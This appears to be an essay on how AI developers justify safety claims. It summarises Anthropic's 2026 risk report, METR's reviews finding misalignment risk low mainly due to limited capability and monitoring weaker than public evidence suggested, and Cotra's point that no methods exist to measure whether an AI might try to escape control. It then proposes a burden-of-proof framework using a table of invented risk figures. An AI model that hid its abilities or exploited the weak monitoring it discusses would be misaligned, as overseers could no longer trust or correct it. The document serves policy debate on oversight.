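*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, which covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, the *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment.

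METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

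So Anthropic's conclusion may have been right even though its argument was weak. Limited ability is also only a temporary reassurance, because the company is trying to make its next model more capable.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but removed nothing from it. METR had much more access for its next study, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to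 avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but it means the public can check less of the reasoning than before and has to trust METR's judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, doubts that anyone is ready to verify safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

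Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court. Developers could take on the first burden now, even if nobody yet knows how to meet the second.

### What an assessment of alternatives could contain

Before training a frontier model, a company could publish an assessment that does the following:

1. States the aim as a danger to reduce, such as the risk of an engineered pandemic, and not as a machine to build.
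2. Lists the alternatives, including existing models, a less autonomous version of the new one, a later launch, measures without AI, combinations of these, and doing nothing.
3. Estimates how much danger each option would remove and add, giving ranges and making the same political assumptions for all of them.
4. Explains why the company rejected each safer option and what evidence would change its mind.
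5. Answers alternatives proposed by outsiders, after independent reviewers have seen the confidential evidence.
6. Sets a date for a new assessment, or an earlier one if the model proves more capable than expected.

The company shouldn't have to assess arms control or vaccine policy from scratch each time. A government body could publish estimates for those measures and update them every year. It could also assess the whole programme of building general AI.

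Suppose a company wants to build an AI that designs vaccines and orders the laboratory work. The invented figures below are percentage points of existential risk.

| Option | Risk removed | Risk added | Net benefit, lowest added risk | Net benefit, highest added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make better use of existing models | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New model that only answers questions | 0.8 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
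| New agent that needs approval for each order | 0.9 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New agent that acts without approval | 1.0 | 0.1–1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The fully autonomous agent looks best if critics have to prove the danger, because they can rely only on the lowest figure for added risk. If the company has to prove safety, it must use the highest figure, which makes the model that only answers questions the best choice.

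The company could improve its case with independent tests. If they cut the highest estimate for the supervised agent from 0.4 to 0.2 points, the agent's net benefit would be at least 0.7, and it would rank above the model that only answers questions. If critics had the burden of proof, the company would have little reason to pay for those tests.
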